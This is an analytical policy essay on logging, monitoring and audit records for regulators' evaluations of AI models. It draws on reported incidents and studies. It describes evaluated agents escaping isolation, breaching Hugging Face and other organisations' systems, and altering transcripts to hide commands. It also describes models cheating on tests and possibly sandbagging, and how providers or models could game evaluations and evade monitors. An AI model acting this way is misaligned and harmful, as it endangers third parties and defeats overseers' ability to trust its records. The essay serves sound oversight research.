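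The best-known precedent is Volkswagen, which the US Environmental Protection Agency accused in 2015 of installing software that detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. Outside the test, the software made the emission controls less effective. Volkswagen didn't need a log of the tests, because the agency had published the procedure. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this would be easier for an AI developer, since it usually knows about every test and controls the system throughout. A car maker has to build the detection into the cars it sells.

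Sometimes a provider doesn't need to detect an evaluation, because it chooses which model to submit. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the Arena before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard did not require providers to publish every variant, and it did not guarantee that the ranked version was the one customers could use.

Evaluators can also get different treatment without anyone intending it. An automated system that misclassifies a test as an attack might block more answers or switch the account to a more cautious model. The evaluator would then underestimate what the model can do for a user who attracts less attention. If the system tightens its filters after a certain number of warnings, it must keep a count of them. Turning off the misuse flags could therefore help here, though it can't stop deliberate routing.

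### Can an outsider detect a swapped model?

Some sellers in the wider market do substitute one model for another. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a named model) at three unofficial resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models*. Eleven endpoints failed a check that identifies models by their style of answering, and three more deviated substantially. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

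Such a check can't prove which model produced an answer, and the resellers are poor stand-ins for a major developer. Individuals who disclosed little about themselves ran 15 of the 17 services the researchers identified, so they had much less reputation to lose. The researchers also avoided contacting the resellers during the study, because contact might have changed how the services behaved. The Commission can't avoid contact under Article 92, because the provider learns of the test from the request for access.

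Detecting a swap from text alone is hard. Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish full models from compressed versions, which are cheaper to run. Classifiers trained on the answers did no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of the answers also failed when only 20% of them came from the compressed model. They concluded that no software-only method worked reliably against a determined provider and saw more promise in secure hardware.

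*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports better results under narrower conditions. The auditor needs a copy of the model that the provider claims to be serving. The auditor sends the provider 200 prompts and uses the copy to measure how improbable each answer is, compared with answers the copy would typically write. Honest providers use different settings, which can shift this measure for all the answers together, so the method first corrects for that shift. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable. The auditor raises an alarm if the count exceeds a limit based on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

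*API-TAIL* wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model supplied 10% of the answers, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier methods, calibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, detected nothing in the settings where the researchers compared them. But *API-TAIL* completely missed one older release, served from its developer's own platform with default settings, at a 10% substitution rate, even with 400 requests.

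An evaluator who doesn't have the weights can compare two sets of answers instead. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the letter "x" and requests one token in reply, together with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly, so the method averages them over repeated requests and tests whether two batches differ by more than chance. In laboratory trials, it could detect a single step of additional training. It could also compare the responses sent to an evaluator's account with those sent to an ordinary customer's, but only where the provider reveals the probabilities. On one large marketplace, 23% of the reachable endpoints revealed them.

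Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They could not tell whether a change came from a new model or from new software or hardware, and the two companies that replied to their questions declined to give details. The changes therefore aren't evidence of cheating, and a difference between two evaluations may have an innocent explanation. The monitoring requests are also easy to recognise because each is just an "x" sent every hour, and Chauvin and colleagues concede that a provider could identify them and answer only those consistently.

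Most of this work is about whether a customer's answers come from the advertised model. A regulator also has to find out whether everyone else receives the model it tested. If the provider serves the genuine model to the regulator and something else to the public, a check from the regulator's own account won't detect the difference, so the regulator has to run the check from an ordinary customer's account after the evaluation.

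The Commission could be unusually well placed to run this check. It can request a model's weights, which could in principle let it use *API-TAIL*'s method on a closed model that no other outsider can run. It would need enough computing power and would have to keep the weights secure. An unreleased model has no public traffic to compare, so the check must wait until customers can use the model.

### Questions that reveal a suspicion

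Suppose the Commission suspects that a model helps users break into industrial control systems, and that the provider's own tests missed this. The Commission's first 300 requests to the model cover many kinds of hacking, but the next 3,000 all concern one make of controller. A lawyer at the provider who sees the content log knows within a day what the Commission is focusing on. The provider could then commission a favourable study, prepare objections to the method, or quietly fix the weakness and argue that the Commission can't reproduce its finding.

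None of these steps changes the answers already collected, and repairing the weakness may make the public safer. But the provider gains time to shape the evidence before the regulator has finished gathering it. Having been warned, the provider may also be less candid if an official later asks when it learned of the problem.

An access log would reveal less of this. It wouldn't identify the controller, but it could still show that the Commission had moved from short questions to long sessions with software tools, and that it had rerun one group of tests after a surprising result.

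A developer who knows the scoring method can also distort the result. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a system that classifies cases as positive or negative. If the developer knows that the evaluator counts only true positives, it can make the system label more cases positive, which raises the score but also produces more false positives.

Most of the harm to an evaluation comes from the provider seeing the questions early. But a provider that knows more about a test may also be able to improve it. After an outside group, now called METR, had tested one of its models, Anthropic said that it could have helped the testers find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. A provider knows its model best, and some tests fail for technical reasons that its engineers could fix in minutes. The evaluator can get this help without giving the provider a live view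 of every question, either by asking for it when needed or by sharing its methods after the test. In an enforcement case, the provider can expect to see evidence eventually, since the draft regulation, as Uuk notes, already had detailed provisions on access to the file.

### Dangerous material in the log

Some test questions are themselves hazardous. An evaluator testing whether a model can exploit a newly discovered flaw in server software may have to describe the flaw before anyone has repaired it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a leak of such test sets could have serious consequences for national security.

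The model's answers may be more dangerous to log than the questions. Evaluators who want to measure the limits of a model's abilities often ask for a version without the usual safeguards, which will answer requests that the public model refuses. A content log of that test would collect the questions and the best answers in one searchable place, sorted by time. Misuse classifiers would also flag much of this content, and the provider may then keep it for longer.

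The logged questions could leak if an attacker broke into the provider's storage, a contractor copied a file, or an engineer used some of the logged traffic to debug another system. The evaluation could still be accurate, but if the questions became public, they would be useless for later tests. An evaluator who fears a leak may also replace its most realistic questions with milder ones, and the result would then understate the danger even if nothing had leaked.

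An access log doesn't contain the prompts or answers, although a thief could use it to work out which account and which night to look for. A provider that doesn't store the prompts and answers removes most of the risk on its side. The evaluator's own log also contains the prompts and answers, so it needs protection too.

### When the model itself notices the test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises the test from the prompt, where the question may be unusually tidy or the company in it obviously fictional. The model could then act more cautiously than in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Uuk mentions this possibility separately from the risk that a provider watches the Commission's tests. He also quotes METR's report on OpenAI's o3 model, which described the evaluation set-up as "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

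A model has to read a prompt to answer it, so it can recognize that the prompt is a test even if nobody logs it. Fresh questions won't solve this problem if they look as artificial as the old ones. More realistic tasks may help, and so may access to the model's internal reasoning.

From outside, a provider treating the evaluator's account differently can look the same as a model reacting to the wording of the prompts, but the evaluator can partly separate the two. It can send identical prompts from its own account and from an ordinary one. If the answers differ consistently, the provider's systems are probably treating the accounts differently. If the answers match, the evaluator can rewrite the prompts to look like everyday work. A change in the answers then suggests that the model is reacting to the wording, although a provider's filter that reads prompts could have the same effect.

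The two problems can also combine. If a provider trains a model on logged evaluations, the model may learn what evaluations look like, even if the provider only wanted more training data. A content log could therefore make later models more likely to recognise tests by themselves.

### Has any of this happened to a regulator?

The argument for switching off logs rests on what a provider could do. Neither Uuk nor Bucknall and colleagues name a provider that has used its logs of a regulator's tests. Cohere's analysis of its Arena traffic is closer to an example, but it involved public questions and Cohere's researchers published it. OpenAI got the FrontierMath problems through a contract rather than from logs.

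The lack of a cited case of a provider's logs spoiling an evaluation is weak evidence that providers behave well. The Commission does not appear to have ordered access to a model under Article 92 yet, so its own tests are unlikely to have produced such a case. A provider that read its logs of another authority's test would also leave few traces visible to outsiders. The most likely sign would be a lower score on new questions than on the original test, which an evaluator can check only if it has held some questions back.

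Without a documented case, the argument for a precaution depends on how burdensome that precaution is. Providers' incentive to look at unpublished questions is reason enough to keep those questions out of content logs, as some providers already do for other customers. It doesn't justify turning off every access record, especially as a provider can recognise the evaluator's account without keeping any record. The Commission could produce the missing evidence by comparing results on old and new questions in every repeated evaluation and publishing the difference.

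## What does a provider lose if it cannot log?

A provider that logs nothing during an evaluation may not notice if someone steals the evaluator's key, an expert opens files the test doesn't need, someone tries to copy the model, or a test harms outsiders. It would also struggle to work out afterwards what went wrong. An access log is enough for some of these purposes. Stopping a harmful test and reconstructing an incident usually also require a record of what the model did, but someone other than the provider can keep that record.

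### Stolen keys

An evaluator's key is more useful to a thief than an ordinary customer's, because evaluators often work with some safeguards switched off. When Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated a security incident at OpenAI for the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers that block hacking requests, and raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). A thief with a key like that could use the unfiltered model to hack on a very large scale.

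An access log is usually enough to notice that an evaluator's key has been stolen. If the evaluator works from one office in Brussels and its key is used from a rented server in another country at 3 a.m., the provider can block the key without reading any prompts. Logging content would help mainly if the thief worked from the evaluator's own computer, where the address looks normal. Even then, the evaluator is better placed to spot the problem, because it knows which requests it sent. If the provider counts 4,600 requests and the evaluator's own log has 4,000, someone else probably sent the other 600.

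The log is much less useful if several people share a credential. Before the incident METR investigated, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for an internal store of software packages. OpenAI removed it from new workloads after agents abused it. Ten experts who all logged in as "the evaluator" would create the same problem, because the provider could see that one of them had opened a file but not which expert it was.

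### Access to weights and source code

BSA's main complaint was that a provider without logs can't verify what evaluators did with its code, weights or production systems. It pointed out that anyone who has the weights can retrain the model for other purposes. It also cited *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND that catalogued 38 ways to attack weights.

Recording how much data leaves the machine does much to guard against theft of the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the 200 answers about server software average 2,000 words, they total about 2.4 megabytes, so the weights are roughly 400,000 times larger. A thief who hid an extra 2.4 megabytes of weights among the answers each day would need more than 1,100 years to copy them all. The method works less well when evaluators study the model's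 internals, because saved measurements of its internal activity can legitimately take up terabytes.

Counting bytes doesn't protect source code, since a valuable training technique may fit in a few kilobytes. A file-access log helps, but BSA expects too much of logs if it thinks they can verify why someone opened a file. An expert might open a file for a good reason and describe its contents to a competitor a year later. Recording every command the expert typed wouldn't prevent that either, and it would expose the evaluator's methods. Confidentiality duties and checks for conflicts of interest have to cover this risk, whether or not the provider keeps logs.

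BSA describes the likely thieves as states and organised criminals. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) recommended matching safeguards to an attacker's capacity and intentions, and combining technical, physical and legal measures. Since July 2026, providers have also had to consider the model under test as a possible attacker, so a log is not safe if that model can reach it. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may find unknown vulnerabilities and try to attack the security controls.

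### Copying the model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on a large number of its answers. This is called distillation. A provider looking for it would start with the volume of requests, which is in the access log.

Honest evaluators can also use a model very heavily. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they spent about $400,000 in free API credits over six days, mostly because they needed AI agents to read more material than people could. The provider can judge whether heavy use is suspicious only if it knows roughly how much use to expect. It could agree on a budget with a known evaluator and cut off requests beyond it, which would limit copying without anyone reading the prompts.

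Logged content would help a provider prove suspected copying, because someone copying a model tends to ask about everything, while an evaluator testing for hacking skills asks about hacking. But a broad test of general ability could look like copying even to a person who reads every question, which makes the content log weaker evidence.

### Stopping a test that harms outsiders

Three incidents in 2026 show which records let people notice a harmful test. They are the best evidence we have of how such records are useful, but they can't show what would happen under an order from the European Commission, because no regulator ran the tests. OpenAI was testing its own models, Anthropic was testing its own with help from a contractor, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is not a regulator.

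AISI's case is the closest to an outside evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

On 28 July, AISI's network monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The alert didn't depend on anyone reading prompts. Staff then checked the agent's activity and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It later reviewed the transcripts of the other runs and learned from them what else the agents had done and whom to warn.

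AISI held both kinds of record and credits its own procedures with discovering the behaviour. By its account, it would not have needed a provider-side log to do so. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, so AISI discovered it up to three days late. AISI had been relying on general network monitoring and is now introducing a system to monitor evaluations as they run.

OpenAI's alerts came early enough, but its response was inadequate. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert on 27 June about unusual network activity, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the package store. They took it offline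 and fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

Network records were probably harder to interpret because the agents were supposed to be hacking, so unusual activity could have been part of the test. The agents' written reasoning would have been more informative, and OpenAI says its current system for monitoring that reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is a strong argument for automated reading of content during dangerous tests. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and its report doesn't give the rate of false alarms.

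Anthropic had records of its evaluations but didn't look at them closely enough at the time. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic started reviewing its own hacking evaluations on 23 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it checked 141,006 runs and had found three incidents by the next day. In six runs, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, because a test environment run by the contractor Irregular was connected to the internet by mistake. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the access.

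Without the stored transcripts, Anthropic might never have learned of these breaches. It acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. A network log alone might have been enough to expose it, since any connection to the internet was a sign that the set-up was wrong.

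### Reconstructing an incident

An access log often shows who was involved in an incident, but investigators usually need content to find out what happened and why. The Hugging Face breach is the best-documented example, because both the victim and the company behind the attack published what they found.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's own security monitoring detected the intrusion. The company then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and had a timeline in hours instead of days. According to a later Hugging Face account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions from logs in a code sandbox the agent had used and matched them with records from its own platform. Hugging Face still didn't know which model was responsible when it disclosed the breach on 16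 July.

OpenAI didn't know either until the two companies compared records. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to files that its agents had stored with another company, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The companies made the connection through credentials, server names and account names, none of which required a log of prompts.

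Wijk and colleagues needed the content of the agents' reasoning and messages to explain their behaviour, because a list of connections could not have shown what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, and a copy of the improvised message board on which about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded from this material that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers.

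Even this record had gaps. Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's data and had to request each set. Their first set, of about 285 transcripts, came from a search for signs of the intrusion, and they got a much fuller set only on a third visit. They estimate that they ended up with slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved.

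Some of the transcripts were also false in places, because agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reported that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts would be compatible if the graders and monitors used a different log, but Wijk and colleagues guessed that a grader would have used transcripts like theirs. A content log from a test of a capable agent therefore needs to be checked against a record the agent can't alter.

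How long the provider keeps the record also matters. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, at least 84 days before the review began, so the 30-day limit that providers often apply to customers' prompts would have removed the April transcripts by then. Having the transcripts also allowed Anthropic to re-examine the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well they pursue what people intend. By the end of August, Anthropic was analysing them in depth together with AISI's case, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its testing before release had not warned it of "misalignment of this severity".

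### Records the law requires

CCIA Europe didn't specify which other laws a provider might break by disabling its logs, but the EU's cybersecurity rules are the most likely source of conflict. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 sets security requirements for cloud companies and certain other digital services under the NIS2 directive, the EU's general law on cybersecurity. Under the regulation, these companies should log, where appropriate, access to systems, logins, the use of privileged accounts, network traffic, and any stopping or pausing of the logs. The regulation doesn't list prompts and answers among the things to log.

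These rules apply to a model provider only if its service counts as cloud computing. If they do apply, the provider could probably switch off a content log for an evaluator without breaching them, as long as it recorded doing so. Switching off every access log would be much harder to justify.

Data-protection law gives a provider reasons both to keep access logs and to limit them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to secure personal data and document any breach, which is difficult without some record of access. It also bars them from keeping personal data longer than they need it. An access log that names individual evaluators is itself personal data, so the provider needs a reason to keep it and a date to delete it.

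Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents. This duty is separate from the cybersecurity duty that CCIA Europe relied on. It doesn't require a content log, but a provider that had switched off its logs and had no access to the evaluator's would have little to report if a test went wrong.

Courts can also require a company to keep data it had promised to delete. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in copyright cases brought by The New York Times and others. OpenAI said the order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data. OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended that September.

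A provider may be unable to keep a promise to delete an evaluator's prompts after 30 days, for reasons outside its control such as a court order to preserve logs. Never logging the prompts avoids this risk. If a provider already under such an order switched off logging for the Commission, a US court might ask whether it had avoided creating evidence, so the provider would be wise to ask that court for an exemption first.

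### What the logs reveal about the provider

Evaluators sometimes need to see a provider's logs, for example to settle a dispute about a score, but those logs can reveal the provider's own secrets. A full content log can contain everything the model received, including instructions the provider adds to each conversation, which users don't normally see. OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the hacking test. An attacker who could read such instructions would have a better idea of how to get round them.

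Misuse flags are sensitive for a similar reason. One flag reveals little, but a long list of prompts with their scores shows which attacks the classifier catches and which it misses.

A model's raw reasoning is valuable to competitors, who could train their own models on it. The private report that Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI had more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

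Incident logs can contain working passwords and other people's secrets. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had breached. Hugging Face's log included credentials and attack commands. The company first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept this material inside the company.

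Wijk and colleagues, by contrast, relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read OpenAI's transcripts, so OpenAI could in principle have recorded their questions. An evaluator who wants to examine a provider's logs in confidence should use a model that the provider doesn't run.

These risks are a reason to control how evaluators see the logs, but they don't justify refusing access altogether. OpenAI showed outsiders more than a thousand transcripts with raw reasoning, but it had them work on its premises and reviewed what they published. It also set the period they could investigate and could redact anything that wasn't already public. A regulator investigating a company for breaking the law couldn't accept those terms.

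### Controlling the environment instead

Providers can avoid many of these problems without reading the tests by controlling where the tests run and what the model can reach. They can give each evaluator a separate key that expires, cap the number of requests, and keep the weights on machines that can't send out large files. They can also run the model's tools in an isolated environment and shut it down if it contacts an unapproved address. Most of the security measures OpenAI announced after the breach work this way, including stricter limits on outgoing connections, two independent layers of network isolation, and tools for halting a whole type of evaluation quickly.

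Keeping only an access log works best for question-and-answer tests. A model that answers the 200 questions about server software and has no tools can't break into anyone's systems during the test. The provider's remaining worries are stolen keys and excessive use, and an access log covers both, so the provider could go without a content log and lose little security. Giving evaluators access to the weights is also manageable if the weights stay on the provider's machines, and secure enclaves might eventually let evaluators work there without the provider being able to watch.

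The case is weaker for agents with tools. OpenAI had isolated its agents, but they escaped through a vulnerability that nobody knew about. Anthropic's models were supposed to have no internet access, but nobody had checked. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to learn what a capable attacker could do, and blocking every risky action would have defeated the purpose of the test. In each case, someone needed to watch what the agents did.

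The evaluator can watch the agents instead of the provider. If the agents' tools run on the evaluator's machines, the evaluator has the network log and can read the transcripts, as AISI did. The provider can then give up its content log if the evaluator monitors the test while it runs, can stop it at any hour, and promises to preserve the transcripts in case of an incident. If the tools run on the provider's machines, the provider needs at least its network and system logs. An automated monitor could also scan the agents' actions and send staff alerts that omit the text, as in the design OpenAI has previewed. These alerts reveal little, and the evaluator should accept that disclosure when the alternative is an agent attacking third parties unnoticed.

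## What must the record be able to prove afterwards?

Suppose the European Commission tests a model and concludes that it gave dangerous help in 30 of 100 runs, where a run is one complete attempt at a test task. The provider replies that the evaluators tested the wrong version, or that their scoring was faulty. If the evaluators kept only the final figure, nobody can settle the argument. An arbitrator would need an audit trail covering every run and how the evaluators scored it.

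### What the record has to contain

Each objection the provider might raise calls for a different part of the record, and the evaluator doesn't always have the best evidence.

| Provider's objection | What the record needs | Who has the best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators tested the wrong version | Version label, time and request ID for each answer | The provider |
| The settings were unusual | Instructions to the model, randomness and reasoning settings, length limits, active safeguards | The evaluator, except for settings on the provider's servers |
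| The answers were harmless | Every prompt and answer in full | The evaluator, or the provider if it keeps a content log |
| A tool or the task was broken | Tool outputs, error messages, version of the test code | Whoever ran the tools |
| The scoring was wrong | Scoring rules, every change to them with its date, each grader's verdict | The evaluator |
| The evaluators picked the worst runs | A list of all runs, with a reason for each one discarded | The evaluator, with the provider's count of requests as a check |

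Most of this list matches *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. The guide isn't binding, and it mainly covers tests that a computer can score, although it says many of its practices also suit tests of agents. A provider can't assume that an evaluator works this way. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, says consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

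The record must show which version of a model was tested, because different versions can share a name. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final version and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual safeguards. If the Commission's 30 dangerous answers came from a version like that, the provider could fairly object that the public can't get those answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the exact version and the active safeguards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also asks whether the tested version differs from the released one.

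An evaluator working through an API can record only the version label that the provider sends back. Even when the version is right, compression or a software fault on the server can make a model perform worse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking for this before the full test by comparing a few early results with published scores. An unreleased model may have no published scores, so the evaluator would have to ask the provider for its own scores.

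Repeating the test can't replace a record of the original answers. A model's answers vary even when its randomness setting is zero, partly because of how the provider's servers group requests. If the provider reran the 100 prompts and got 18 dangerous answers instead of 30, the gap would be about two standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twenty. The rerun would cast some doubt on the 30% rate, but it wouldn't show that the evaluators had misreported any answer.

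Leaving out runs can change the rate even if no one alters an answer. Suppose the evaluator made 140 runs and left out 40. If those 40 crashed before the model replied, 30 out of 100 is fair. If the model refused to help in all 40, the rate should be 30 out of 140, or 21%. Leaving out incomplete runs is normal practice, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) does so in its worked example. But a provider can tell a crash from a refusal only if the evaluator kept the logs of the runs it left out. The evaluator should also label each run as debugging, tuning or part of the final test, preferably before seeing the result.

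Scoring causes more subtle errors. A simple scorer might search each answer for the name of a dangerous technique, and would then count "I won't explain" followed by that name as dangerous help. If eight of the 30 answers it counted were refusals, the correct count is 22. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes negation handling among its checks for scorers of this type. When another AI model does the scoring, the record must also include that model's instructions and verdicts.

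People can also reasonably disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Dubois and colleagues recommend using several human graders for these judgements, and the record should keep each grader's verdict as well as the majority's. Evaluators sometimes have good reason to revise their scoring rules after seeing early answers. But if 20 answers counted as dangerous under the first rules and 30 under the revised ones, the provider is entitled to know when the rules changed, why, and who had seen the first result.

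### What reading the transcripts changes

A transcript is the full log of a run, including the task, the model's comments and actions, and what its tools returned. Reading transcripts can change a result by far more than chance does.

The clearest example is METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such runs:

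| How METR treats cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Excluding the runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

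No rule for counting runs in which the model cheated is obviously right. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. In a hacking test, breaking into the scoring system is itself evidence of hacking skill. A provider that wants a low score and a regulator worried about danger would therefore choose different rules. METR had a standard rule before it saw the results. An evaluator who chose a rule afterwards would have trouble convincing anyone that the results hadn't influenced the choice.

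CAISI found smaller effects when it used AI tools to search its older transcripts in 2025. GPT-5 had solved three hacking puzzles in the Cybench test by looking up published solutions, and o3 had solved one that way. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software faults, o4-mini passed the automatic checks on five of 498 tasks without properly fixing the fault. In another test, GPT-4o had to exploit a particular vulnerability to make a server stop responding. It flooded the server with random data instead, and passed because the scorer checked only whether the server had stopped. CAISI had people confirm the successful cases, but its tools may have missed others.

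Some of the faults were in CAISI's own set-up. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, one prompt forbade models to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the source code. CAISI also learned, from transcripts that other evaluators had published, that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. A provider would have had good reason to dispute the resulting scores, but it couldn't have discovered that reason from the scores alone.

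The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it checked had tried to cheat in its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats its rates as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that read the transcripts may have missed some attempts. Asking the models could not replace reading the transcripts, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

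Transcripts can also show that a low score is misleading. Dubois and colleagues investigated an unexpectedly low score on Cybench and found that the model had refused some steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. Part of the low score was therefore due to unwillingness, and a less cautious version of the model might have done better. Searching for phrases like "sorry" missed many refusals, so they had an AI model sort whole transcripts into four categories, including one for avoiding a task without openly refusing.

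Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect than refusal. A model that gives a wrong answer on purpose may produce the same transcript as one that made a mistake. Written reasoning might reveal the difference, but UK AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, so a transcript with no sign of deliberate underperformance is only weak evidence that a model did its best.

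Reviewers can't recover information that the evaluator never saved. The documentation of *Transect* (2026), a tool for reviewing long agent runs, says this limit applies to its own analyses. UK AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning because it didn't have full access to those models' reasoning. A provider that withholds a model's reasoning during a test therefore limits what anyone can later prove about why the model acted as it did, even in the provider's own defence.

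### What the provider may see

The EU's 2026 regulation gives a provider the right to answer the evidence before the Commission can fine it. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings, and Article 7 then gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, not counting purely evidential annexes. The Commission can ignore a late reply, but it can extend the deadline if the provider asks in time and gives reasons. Three weeks is plenty of time to review 100 short answers but could be tight for 100 agent runs that each lasted hours, especially as nothing in the regulation delays the start of the reply period until the provider has seen the file.

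Article 8 lets the provider see the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. The provider itself gets every document those findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. Unredacted documents go only to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the provider must name to the Commission in advance. These people can't be employees of the provider and can't pass on what they read. The Commission can require them to read some or all of the documents on its premises.

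This arrangement can work well for a dispute about scoring. An outside expert could read all 100 exchanges, find the eight refusals that the evaluators had counted as dangerous help, and report that the correct figure is 22, without revealing any of the questions to the provider. The provider also can't lawfully train a model on anything it learns from the file, because Article 8 limits the use of those documents to the case and related proceedings.

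It works less well when only the provider's engineers would recognise the problem. An outsider might see a harmless error message in a transcript where an engineer would see that the server had cut off every long answer. The expert isn't allowed to show it to the engineer. Within a week of getting access, the outside team can ask the Commission for a redacted version to show the provider, or for access for more named outsiders. The Commission can grant this only exceptionally, and only if the provider's defence can't do without it. The regulation doesn't ban the experts from later working for the provider, but they have to tell the Commission if they do so within three years of the investigation's end, and must still keep the documents secret.

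The exceptions weaken the provider's position further:

- *Harm to whoever supplied a document.* In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts if disclosure would do its supplier more harm than the provider's defence can justify. An institute that lent the Commission a secret test set might ask for this.
- *The Commission's own papers.* The right of access doesn't cover "confidential information, correspondence, and internal documents" of the Commission, the scientific panel and other authorities. Read broadly, this could include discarded runs and early drafts of the scoring rules. The Commission may still disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement, but the regulation has no matching sentence for information that would help the provider.
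- *Urgent measures.* The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, on the basis of a first impression of the evidence. The right to see the file doesn't apply yet at that stage.

The exception for internal papers is the most worrying, because the record of a test that the AI Office runs itself could consist largely of such papers. A provider could challenge a broad reading of the exception in court, since the regulation's recitals cite the right to see one's file under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission could avoid such a challenge by putting the whole evaluation record in the part of the file that outside experts can read.

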